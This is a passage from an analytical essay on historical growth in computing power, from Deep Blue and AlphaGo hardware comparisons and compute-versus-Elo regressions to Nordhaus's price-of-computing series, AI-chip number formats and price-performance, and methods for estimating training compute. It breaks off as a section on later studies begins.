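Deep Blue shows the opposite problem, because its speed came from chips that could only play chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, describes the machine in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). (He is not the Hsu whose lecture slides cover solved games.) Thirty general-purpose computers searched the first eight plies from the current position in software. Then 480 chess chips searched the last four plies, handling more than 99% of the positions. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second,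 so the machine's maximum was about a billion. In practice it sustained 200 million, because splitting a search among so many chips wastes some of their time.

In the same year, a leading chess program for home computers, Chessmaster 5000, examined 15,000 to 20,000 moves a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. That is about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, a difference of 29 years on the trend line. Twenty years later, Stockfish ran 64 threads in its match with AlphaZero and searched about a third as many positions a second as Deep Blue, so a growth rate calculated from Deep Blue and Stockfish alone would be negative.

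After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its designers decided that their first priority was to put as much chess knowledge on the chip as possible, and that speed came second. Feng-hsiung Hsu thought more work on the software could have doubled or quadrupled the speed, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

### Converting Deep Blue's speed into operations

Deep Blue's positions per second can't be compared with a Go program's FLOP/s without a conversion, and there is no good way to make one. Each chess chip had separate circuits for listing the legal moves, scoring the position and controlling the search. These circuits worked in parallel and finished a position in about ten clock cycles. Feng-hsiung Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an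 ordinary computer running up to 8 trillion instructions per second.

This figure is probably too high, because the 40,000 is a maximum and the chips often stopped after a quick estimate. A search that tries every move reaches many positions in which one side has thrown away a piece, and fully evaluating those would be wasted effort. In a typical 12-ply search, 60 to 90% of positions are off balance by more than a pawn.

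IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* gives a speed of 11.38 billion FLOP/s, about 700 times lower. That is 57 floating-point operations per position, so the figure presumably covers only the general-purpose computers and leaves out the chess chips, which did nearly all the computation. Choosing one figure over the other changes a growth rate measured over 20 years by 0.14 OOMs a year, as much as the entire trend in chess.

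FLOP/s has a similar problem at the other end of the series. Jouppi and colleagues list no floating-point speed for the first TPU because it works with integers. It runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed when multiplying 16-bit numbers. Any AlphaGo total in FLOP/s has to either leave out its TPUs or count integer operations as floating-point ones.

### Did AlphaGo use 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power?

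Thompson and colleagues compare the two machines by counting processors:

1. Deep Blue had 30 chips containing 480 specialised processors, or 16 per chip.
2. AlphaGo had 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs when it beat Lee Sedol, 2,248 chips in all. If each held 16 processors as well, AlphaGo had about 36,000, or 75 times as many as Deep Blue.
3. Chips had become 100 times better in the two decades between the matches, a figure they take from a textbook on computer architecture.
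4. Multiplying 75 by 100 gives 7,500.

The number 16 comes from a misreading of Deep Blue's design. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, the 480 processors were themselves the chips, and the 30 were computers, each controlling 16 chess chips mounted on two cards. The number 16 therefore doesn't indicate how many processors a 2016 chip contained.

Thompson and colleagues admit in a footnote that the true ratio may be much larger, since a single TPU has about 65,000 multipliers (exactly 65,536, in a 256 by 256 grid). Counting each multiplier as a processor gives the 48 TPUs more than three million processors and raises the ratio from 7,500 to about 660,000. This overstates the ratio because a multiplier is not comparable to a chess chip. A multiplier performs one small multiplication and addition per tick, while a chess chip processes a whole position in ten ticks.

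The count of CPUs is doubtful too. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* put AlphaGo's hardware at 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, about 25 times as many as the single-computer version had. That computer must have had about 48 CPUs, far more separate chips than one machine normally holds, so DeepMind was probably counting cores. If the 1,920 CPUs were also cores, each should count as one processor, not 16, and the ratio falls to about 1,500.

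Business Insider had also taken its figures from a paper published before the match, and they are the same as those Wedd lists for the earlier games against Fan Hui. The machines that beat Lee used TPUs, as IEEE Spectrum's *Expect Deeper and Cheaper Machine Learning* later reported, but Google hadn't yet told the public about them. With the older hardware and 16 processors per chip, the ratio would be 4,600.

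The machines' speeds provide another check. Together, 48 first-generation TPUs could do at most 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is 550 times Feng-hsiung Hsu's figure for Deep Blue and 390,000 times IBM's. The table shows the growth rate each ratio implies over the 19 years from 1997 to 2016.

| Method | AlphaGo's computing power relative to Deep Blue's | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one processor | 470 | 38% |
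| Peak speed of the TPUs alone, against 8 trillion instructions a second | 550 | 39% |
| One processor per CPU, 16 per GPU or TPU | 1,500 | 47% |
| 16 processors per chip, as Thompson and colleagues assume | 7,500 | 60% |
| Peak speed of the TPUs alone, against 11.38 billion FLOP/s | 390,000 | 97% |
| 65,536 processors per TPU, 16 per other chip | 660,000 | 102% |

The published estimate falls within the range, but nothing in its derivation makes it better than the estimates near it. The two largest ratios are the least believable, since one ignores Deep Blue's chess chips and the other treats a multiplier as equal to one of those chips. Excluding those two ratios leaves a ratio between several hundred and several thousand, and growth of roughly 40 to 60% a year.

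The date of the comparison affects the result as much as the method does. In December 2017, less than two years after the match with Lee, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had outperformed the version of AlphaGo that beat him. AlphaZero played on one machine with four TPUs. Counting 16 processors per chip, the four TPUs had only 13 times Deep Blue's computing power.

### How much strength more computing adds

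Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points among the 31 chess programs with both a rating and a speed, and 246 more among 104 Go programs. A player with a 242-point lead has an expected score of 80%. Doubling the computing power corresponds to 73 points, or an expected score of 60%. Each further 73 points requires another doubling, which is why the paper's title refers to *exponentially more* computing power.

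In the other fields, a tenfold increase goes with these improvements:

- a third of a degree Fahrenheit off the average error in temperature forecasts;
- 43 percentage points on BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling, after allowing for the fact that the easiest wells go first;
- 6.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one.

The chess figure agrees with what builders of chess machines had found. When IBM's team planned Deep Blue, they expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson (not a member of Neil Thompson's team) played his chess machine Belle against itself at different search depths. Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that each extra ply added about 200 points. He estimates that, with good alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions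 to search by about six, so 200 points per ply is about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed. In a later experiment with Belle, the gains shrank beyond a depth of seven.

Elo gains from faster hardware have to shrink eventually because of the way Elo works. AlphaZero scored 64% in its unbeaten match against Stockfish, which is a lead of only 100 points. If Stockfish could draw 72% of its games against any opponent, no opponent could earn a rating more than 100 points above it by playing it, whatever hardware the opponent had. Silver and colleagues point out that draws compress the scale more at the top of chess than in shogi or Go.

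The close match between 242 and 246 is partly luck, because one figure is per tenfold increase in positions and the other per tenfold increase in FLOP/s, and Go ratings are much rougher. Most records of early Go programs contain only the human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker side gets at the start. In 1997, for example, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 handicap stones. Handtalk beat two of them and lost to the third, which places it at about 6-kyu, the level of an average club player.

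Thompson and colleagues converted ranks like this into Elo with a scale from the European Go Federation. The scale stops at 2940, the level of the highest professional rank, so for stronger programs they used ratings from the developers. They chose to count the difference between one professional rank and the next as a quarter of a stone, while Wedd counted it as a third.

The effect of computing power on Go also varied over time. Wedd thinks that faster processors helped Go programs very little between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search then made extra processors useful again. The figure of 246 is an average over both periods when faster hardware made little difference and periods when it helped a lot.

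### What the correlation can show

Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in Elo among the chess programs and 49% among the Go programs. Thompson and colleagues treat these percentages as the shares of progress that computing power explains. The share is 73 to 94% in weather forecasting, depending on how many days ahead the forecast is, and 87% in protein folding. For BP it is 85% of the variation left after removing the trend over time.

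These shares would be misleading if programs improved steadily while computers got faster. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed adds only 100 Elo points and better programming adds 20 points every year. Computing power grows by 0.14 OOMs a year, so faster machines add 14 of the 34 points gained each year. A regression of Elo on computing power alone would attribute all 34 points to the machines and give a gain of 243 points per tenfold increase, almost exactly the published figure. R² would be close to 100%, even though better programming produced most of the gain.

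Thompson and colleagues partly accept this. They say that the share due to computing power includes the changes to algorithms that programmers needed to make use of it. Monte Carlo tree search therefore counts towards that share, because it allowed Go programs to exploit more processors. This definition is reasonable, but a share defined this way can't be used to estimate what faster machines would have achieved with the old programs.

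They also ran a stricter test that compared changes rather than levels, checking whether larger increases in computing power from one observation to the next went with larger increases in performance. Two quantities that merely rise over the same decades would fail this test. The effect in Go was fairly strong, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, though computing power now explained only 24% of the variation. In chess the gain fell to 93 points, barely distinguishable from zero, and the share explained fell to 3%. For weather, only the three-day forecast showed a clear effect.

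Thompson and colleagues reply that this test is harsh, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The chess result is also poor evidence either way. Its typical error is almost 1,800 Elo points, about the difference between a beginner and a world champion, and it oddly rests on 82 observations when the growth series has only 43 programs.

The team's main reply is that engineers in these fields have already established cause and effect by experiment, so the team doesn't rely on statistics to do so. NOAA can let a forecast that must be ready in an hour run for two hours and see how much better it gets. It uses such results to justify buying a faster computer. The team also argues that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines if they didn't work. They admit that the case is weaker for chess after 1997, when developers began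 to spend less on hardware.

Experiments like these show that more computing improves results. In Belle's games against itself, for example, only the depth of the search changed. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero and Stockfish different amounts of time per move and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time.

But an experiment can confirm an effect found by correlation and still give a different size for it. Thompson and colleagues include an experiment on protein folding, with data from Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers. Its scientists kept the program the same and had it calculate more candidate shapes for each protein. Ten times the computation raised the score by 0.003 to 0.008, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, though the paper's text calls this 3 to 8%. That is less than one point on the 100-point scale, compared with 6.7 in the correlation across five different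 systems. The comparison is rough, because calculating more candidate shapes is only one way to use computation. Still, most of the 6.7 points probably came from better programs, or from programs that could use the extra computation better. In chess, experiments and correlations agree much more closely, at least for the shallow searches of the early 1980s.

### Moravec's chart of computer chess

The roboticist Hans Moravec had connected chess ratings with computing power more than 20 years earlier. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plotted the ratings of chess machines from 800 in 1956, the level of a beginner, to over 2700 in 1997. He attributed the rise to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, "and especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

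Ten-millionfold growth in 41 years is 0.17 OOMs, or 48%, a year, which means doubling every 21 months. Thompson and colleagues' rate for chess is 38% a year. The difference is small given that Moravec used two endpoints and Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to 43 programs. Moravec's chart also ends with Deep Blue, by far the fastest machine of its day, while theirs continues for another 22 years, mostly with programs on ordinary hardware. If Moravec's count had ended with Chessmaster 5000 instead, the rate would have been about 18%.

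His figures imply a gain of about 270 Elo points per tenfold increase, again close to 242. The chart rises smoothly, but the ratings behind it are uncertain. Regan notes that no version of a chess machine played more than about a dozen games against people under tournament conditions, and the US Chess Federation calls any rating based on 25 games or fewer provisional. He therefore rated the machines by comparing their moves with those of a much stronger program. He put Deep Blue's 1997 play at 2850 ± 190 and that of Chess 4.7, the best program of 1978, at 2120 ± 490. He concludes that the early ratings were basically right, but the margins of error are wide enough for a curve to fit as well as a straight line.

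The chart flattens at the end. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought II, searched 11 plies and already had a rating near 2700. Deep Blue searched 13 plies, but Moravec put its rating at only 2700 to 2750, well below the line through the earlier machines. In 1990 its designers had predicted a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies.

Moravec also used the chart to support his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he had scaled up from the retina. Deep Blue had about 3% of the estimated power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. He had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so the match could hardly have contradicted the estimate. If Deep Blue had needed 1% or 10% of the brain's power to win, Moravec could have made the same argument with that number.

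## Hardware measured by standard operations and by price

Researchers can also estimate computing growth without game programs, by rating every machine on the same basic arithmetic and dividing by its cost to see how much more a dollar buys each year. By this measure, computing improved by about 55% a year from the 1940s to the early 2000s, although the rate varied widely between decades. For AI chips sold since 2023, the figure is 49%. Both rates depend on which machines are included, and figures for recent chips also depend on how precisely the chip stores numbers.

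### Nordhaus's standard operation

Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He linked several tests to rate them all on one scale, where hand calculation counts as 1. One link is the VAX 11-780, which was for years the standard for measuring other computers. He rated it at about 150 million times a person's speed, so a later machine that runs a benchmark program ten times as fast as the VAX is rated at about 1.5 billion.

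A formula by Moravec links the early adding machines to computers. In the form given by Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, an early version of the same study, it is:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is the estimated number of bits of information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Suppose a machine has 640 bits of memory and 32-bit words, adds in one microsecond and multiplies in five. It handles about 47 bits every 1.5 microseconds, or 32 million bits a second.

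Errors could build up along such a chain. To check, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, and 410 billion times as fast according to the chain. The two figures are close, though the test covered only addition and multiplication.

Results from modern benchmarks differ more. On the same 30 personal computers, over 11 months in 1998 and 1999, one suite of office programs showed performance per dollar rising 46% a year and another showed 27%. Nordhaus asked the publishers why and got no explanation.

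### Dollars and hours of work

Nordhaus priced computation by calculating what a machine costs per hour of use. For each year, he charged 10% of the purchase price for interest and 10% for wear, and assumed 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour, plus running costs.

He then compared this cost with either the general price level or wages. A million standard computations take 278 hours by hand. At nineteenth-century wages of $1.65 an hour in 2006 prices, that labor cost about $460.

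| Standard | Improvement, 1850–2006 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 2.05 trillion | 20% |
| Computation per dollar, adjusted for inflation | 7.1 trillion | 21% |
| Computation per hour's wages | 73 trillion | 23% |

(The article's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.)

The last figure is ten times the one above it because real wages rose about tenfold. Nordhaus sees two advantages in measuring the price of computing against wages. It compares the cost of a computer with the cost of the labour it might replace, and it avoids the circularity of using a general price index, which already includes the falling price of computers. But the wage-based figure also reflects the growth of the whole economy, so the inflation-adjusted figure is a better measure of the growth of computing alone.

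### The break in the 1940s

Nearly all of the improvement came after the Second World War, and a statistical test puts the break at 1944. Early machines had only a modest advantage over people. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. The typical device was 18 times as fast as a person between 1900 and 1939, and 118,000 times as fast in the 1950s.

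An average of 21% a year since 1850 therefore describes neither period. The 2001 working paper gives 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The published article gives a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945, which is equivalent to annual growth of 57%.

The growth rate varied widely even after the break. The table compares the final article with an intermediate version, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), which used 187 devices. All rates are ordinary percentages for computation per inflation-adjusted dollar.

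| 2002 version | Growth per year | 2007 article | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 67% | 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1950–1960 | 59% | 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1960–1970 | 30% | 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1970–1980 | 29% | 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1980–1990 | 70% | 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1990–2001 | 80% | 1995–2006 | 84% |

Growth in the fastest decade was either 80% or 110%, depending partly on where the decades begin. Both versions show a slowdown around the 1970s, which Nordhaus couldn't explain.

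The typical machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, but computation cost less than a tenth as much, largely because small personal computers had joined the sample. From the 1940s to the early 2000s, the speed of the typical machine grew by about 41% a year, close to the 38% that Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs. Most of the difference between 38% and 55% therefore comes from cheaper machines.

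The figures from before 1940 are the least reliable. Nordhaus began with data that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had compiled. He asked how they had rated the earliest machines but got no useful answer. He later gathered data on 32 early technologies, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12.

### Why official prices fall more slowly

Nordhaus estimates that the real price of computing power fell by 40% a year from 1969 to 2005 (51% in his logarithmic terms). The US government's price index for computers and peripheral equipment fell by about 20% a year. Over 35 years, computing would become about 50 million times cheaper at his rate and roughly a thousand times cheaper at the official rate.

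Government statisticians track computer prices with a hedonic index. They estimate from market prices what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or a DVD drive, and then adjust the price of a new model for the features it has gained. Nordhaus points out that the official indexes contained no direct measure of performance, so they could miss a gain in speed that didn't show up in the listed features.

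The official index also covers the whole computer, not just the processor. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for things like disk drives, software and assembly, whose prices fall more slowly. If the processor makes up a quarter of a computer's value and gets 50% cheaper while everything else gets 10% cheaper, the index falls by 20%. Including printers, terminals and other peripherals slowed the official decline by about three more percentage points a year, according to the 2002 version.

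The official index may therefore be a fair guide to the cost of an office computer, but it isn't a good measure of how fast computation has become cheaper.

Nordhaus's declines are also steeper than those in other academic studies. For 1990 to 2002 he gives a decline of 57.5% a year, but this is only 44% as an ordinary percentage. Paul Chwelos, who also measured performance, found a decline of 37% a year for desktop computers in the 1990s. A hedonic study by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport found 38%. Since those two methods gave nearly the same result, the choice of method can't explain the whole difference from the official figures.

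### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec's series counts millions of instructions per second, or MIPS. An instruction is one basic order to a processor, such as to add two numbers. Two machines with the same MIPS can do different amounts of useful work, because dividing takes more work than adding and a chip with a simple instruction set needs more instructions to do the same job. Nordhaus compares using MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000, and recent studies mostly use peak FLOP/s, the most floating-point operations a chip could in theory perform each second.

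AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series, including one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber and two by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

| Series | Measured per dollar | Years for a tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | Standard operations | 5.3 | 55% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 | 56% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, since the 1940s | MIPS | 5.6 | 51% |
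| Sandberg and Bostrom, since the 1940s | FLOP/s | 7.7 | 35% |

The first three rates agree well, but they aren't independent. Nordhaus's working paper and Muehlhauser and Rieber's series both rely heavily on Moravec's data. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus then drew on for his 2007 article.

The last two rows are more informative because the same researchers took both from the same collection. Changing the unit from instructions to floating-point operations lowered the rate by 16 percentage points. Over 60 years, that reduces the total gain by a factor of more than 800.

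AI Impacts also found a slowdown. From about 2011 to 2017, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar for the cheapest hardware grew only 15 to 26% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes 10 to 16 years.

### Number formats on AI chips

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven decimal digits of precision, while a four-bit number can take only 16 values. Many AI calculations work well with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits usually lets a chip perform twice as many operations a second. An operation on a new chip can therefore involve much less work than one on an old chip.

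*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. The newest, the B300, can perform 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations. The table compares it with the P100 of 2016, which performed 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300's 16-bit speed is estimated as half its 8-bit speed.

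| Format used for the B300 | Trillions of operations per second | Gain over the P100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 118-fold | 70% |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 237-fold | 84% |
| 4-bit | 14,000 | 737-fold | 108% |

Only the first row uses the same format for every chip. All three rows cover the same chips and dates, so the extra growth in the other two comes entirely from the change of format.

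NVIDIA's comparison, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, mixes formats in this way. It compares the P100's 16-bit speed with the 4-bit speed of the 2024 B200, which is 20,000 trillion operations per second. The gain is a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's rated speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Dividing by two for sparsity and by four for the shorter format leaves a gain of about 132-fold, or 84% a year.

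Number formats can't keep shrinking, either, because only two halvings remain between four bits and one. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore consider Huang's law a poor guide to the future, as well as an overestimate of past progress.

There are two common ways to compare hardware that operates on numbers of different lengths. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations throughout, which keeps the series consistent but leaves out the faster formats that newer chips offer. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip gets the same score if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

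This second correction is incomplete because the B300 is about three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, not twice. Epoch AI rates the GB300, from the same generation, at roughly 200 times the P100's performance. The ratio is 184 using the B300's 4-bit speed and 118 using its 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI probably used the 4-bit speed. If so, some of the growth in its series still comes from the shorter format.

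### What a dollar buys in AI chips

The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calculated the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The estimate covers 24 types of chip and gives more weight to the types buyers spent more on. After adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%.

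The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300. A trend that covers little more than one change of chip generation is weak evidence about long-run growth. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of 40% a year, from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second per dollar.

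Epoch AI's figures for individual chips show how much depends on which ones a series follows.

| Chips followed | Period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 49% |
| NVIDIA's H100, then its GB300 | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 48% |
| Amazon's Trainium2, then Google's TPU v6e | Early 2024 to late 2025 | 21% |
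| NVIDIA's H100 only | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 8% |

At the end of 2025, the TPU v6e offered two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar. But Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, while NVIDIA's price includes its large profit margin. An outside buyer would probably have to pay more for a TPU than the price used in this comparison.

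Over the longer period from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit operations and 31% for 32-bit operations. With sparsity, the rates are 50% and 40%. They didn't adjust prices for inflation, so all four rates are slightly low. NVIDIA doesn't normally publish prices for its best chips, and the team had to leave about a third of the chips out of this part of the analysis.

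Earlier studies by Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew 30% a year for both formats. The studies covered 170 devices from many makers and treated a chip's ordinary circuits separately from its tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined the two because they share the limited space on a chip. The combined figure is more useful to a buyer training neural networks, since the tensor cores do most of that computation.

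### Exponential or faster than exponential

If price-performance grows exponentially, its doubling time is constant and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. Kurzweil's chart starts in 1900, and its line bends upward, indicating super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 online essay, argues that the bend is real. It extends the chart with a cheap graphics chip, AMD's RX 7600, which delivers 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $270, and finds that the new point fits Kurzweil's curve. By then the curve's doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years, while recent studies had found two to three years. The essay attributes this difference to the way each technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. A study limited to graphics chips would show that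 technology levelling off but would not include its replacement. By 2030, computation would be about ten times cheaper than in 2023 if the trend were exponential, and about a thousand times cheaper if it were super-exponential.

A simpler explanation for the bend may be that Nordhaus found almost no growth before 1944 and fast growth afterwards. A smooth curve fitted to that pattern has to bend upward, and if extended it will keep getting steeper even if growth after 1944 was constant. His postwar growth rates don't rise steadily either. They fell from 57% to 24% over four decades, jumped to 110% and then fell to 84%. The jump came as microprocessors spread, which fits the idea of one technology replacing another, but a single jump isn't enough to show that growth keeps accelerating.

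A former chip designer makes a similar objection in the replies to the essay. On a list of the cheapest hardware for each period, the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending with the RX 7600 took 11. Annual growth therefore slowed from 115% to 67% and then 52%, during the same years that the essay's curve gets steeper.

A chip's position on the chart also depends heavily on the number format. The essay lists a consumer chip, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, at 83 trillion operations a second for $1,600. According to another reply, this is the chip's general-purpose speed, and its tensor cores can perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Using the second figure gives about eight times as many operations per dollar, which is equivalent to seven and a half years of progress at a doubling time of two and a half years.

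So far, AI chips have followed the slower path. Epoch AI's average for their performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, as the essay's exponential projection implies. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have meant a nearly eightfold gain. This isn't a strict test, because Epoch AI's average isn't the same measure as the cheapest consumer chip.

Physics also limits how long either trend can last. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and practical circuits need many times more to work reliably. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, uses energy limits to set a ceiling on computation per dollar. It assumes at most 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Spreading the cost of the hardware over ten years gives 10²³ FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware,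 about 100,000 times the figure for an H100.

At 49% growth a year, chips would reach that ceiling about 29 years after the H100. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, they would reach it in about 15 years, or sooner if the doubling time kept shrinking. The ceiling is very uncertain, and other bottlenecks could stop progress earlier.

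## Computation used to train milestone learning systems

Training compute reflects how many chips developers buy and how long they run them, as well as each chip's price and speed. Until 2010 it grew by roughly 48% a year, close to the rates for chess programs and for computation per dollar. Since then it has grown four- to fivefold a year. The recent rate is less certain in one respect, because most leading developers no longer publish the facts needed to calculate it.

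### Two ways to estimate training compute

A researcher can count the operations in the training process, or work out how many operations the hardware must have performed. OpenAI used both methods in 2018. The first is:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

A neural network processes each example mostly by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. One multiplication and one addition count as two operations. After the network produces an answer, a second calculation works backward through it to find how each weight (an adjustable number) should change. This takes about twice as much work as producing the answer, so the whole training step takes about three times as much, hence the factor of three.

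AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds for each image. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, presumably from less rounded inputs. That is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI prefers. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

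The second method is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For AlexNet's two chips, running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed, the result is:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% more than the count. The agreement is impressive because the two methods share no inputs. The count uses the network's design and dataset size, and this estimate uses the chips and the training time.

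The two methods agree less closely for other systems. For a 2016 Google system that searched automatically for good network designs, the count gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and the hardware method gives 2.8 × 10²¹.

Utilisation is the weakest input in the hardware method. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. Epoch AI later found utilisation estimates for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Over six years, that would compound to a factor of 1.8, and a researcher who kept assuming 33% would miss the increase.

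Counting can also require guesses. OpenAI calculated the computation used to train a research version of Google's 2016 translation system from its chips and training time. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI multiplied the research version's figure by 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. This choice alone could make the total three times too high or too low.

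OpenAI aimed to estimate training computation within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012. For earlier systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because computer designs varied more and many papers left out hardware details.

The count is simpler for a language model. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiply-add, or two FLOP, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so the total is roughly six FLOP per weight per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ that Epoch AI lists.

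Some other values in Epoch AI's list are less reliable. In 2018, OpenAI gave only upper limits for the computation used to train the systems in two well-known papers, one on generating images and one on representing words as numbers. Epoch AI lists the same numbers, 5.2 × 10¹⁷ and 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, as estimates.

The two organisations also disagree about Seq2Seq, a 2014 Google translation system. OpenAI gives 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and Epoch AI gives 5.6 × 10¹⁹, nearly eight times as much. However, OpenAI's published factors multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹, and Epoch AI's figure is about five times that. Google got its best results by combining five networks, so Epoch AI probably counted all five and OpenAI only one.

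### The studies from 2018 to 2022

OpenAI based its 3.4-month doubling time for 2012 to 2018 on 15 systems. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that it used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to developers using more chips at once. Until 2014 most results came from one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016 the largest training runs used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns because developers could split each batch of training examples among only a limited number of chips. After 2016 developers learned to train on much larger batches and to test many network designs in parallel. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

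In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 by adding systems from ten older papers, starting with the perceptron, an early learning machine. Training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase would have taken 36 years instead of five. The data show little effect from the AI winters, periods when funding for AI collapsed.

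Errors in individual estimates change these rates only modestly. If AlphaGo Zero's total were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months. A tenfold error at one end of the older series would change a 24-month doubling time to 21 or 27 months.

Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published its study. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

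Sevilla and colleagues then fitted separate trends to three groups of systems:

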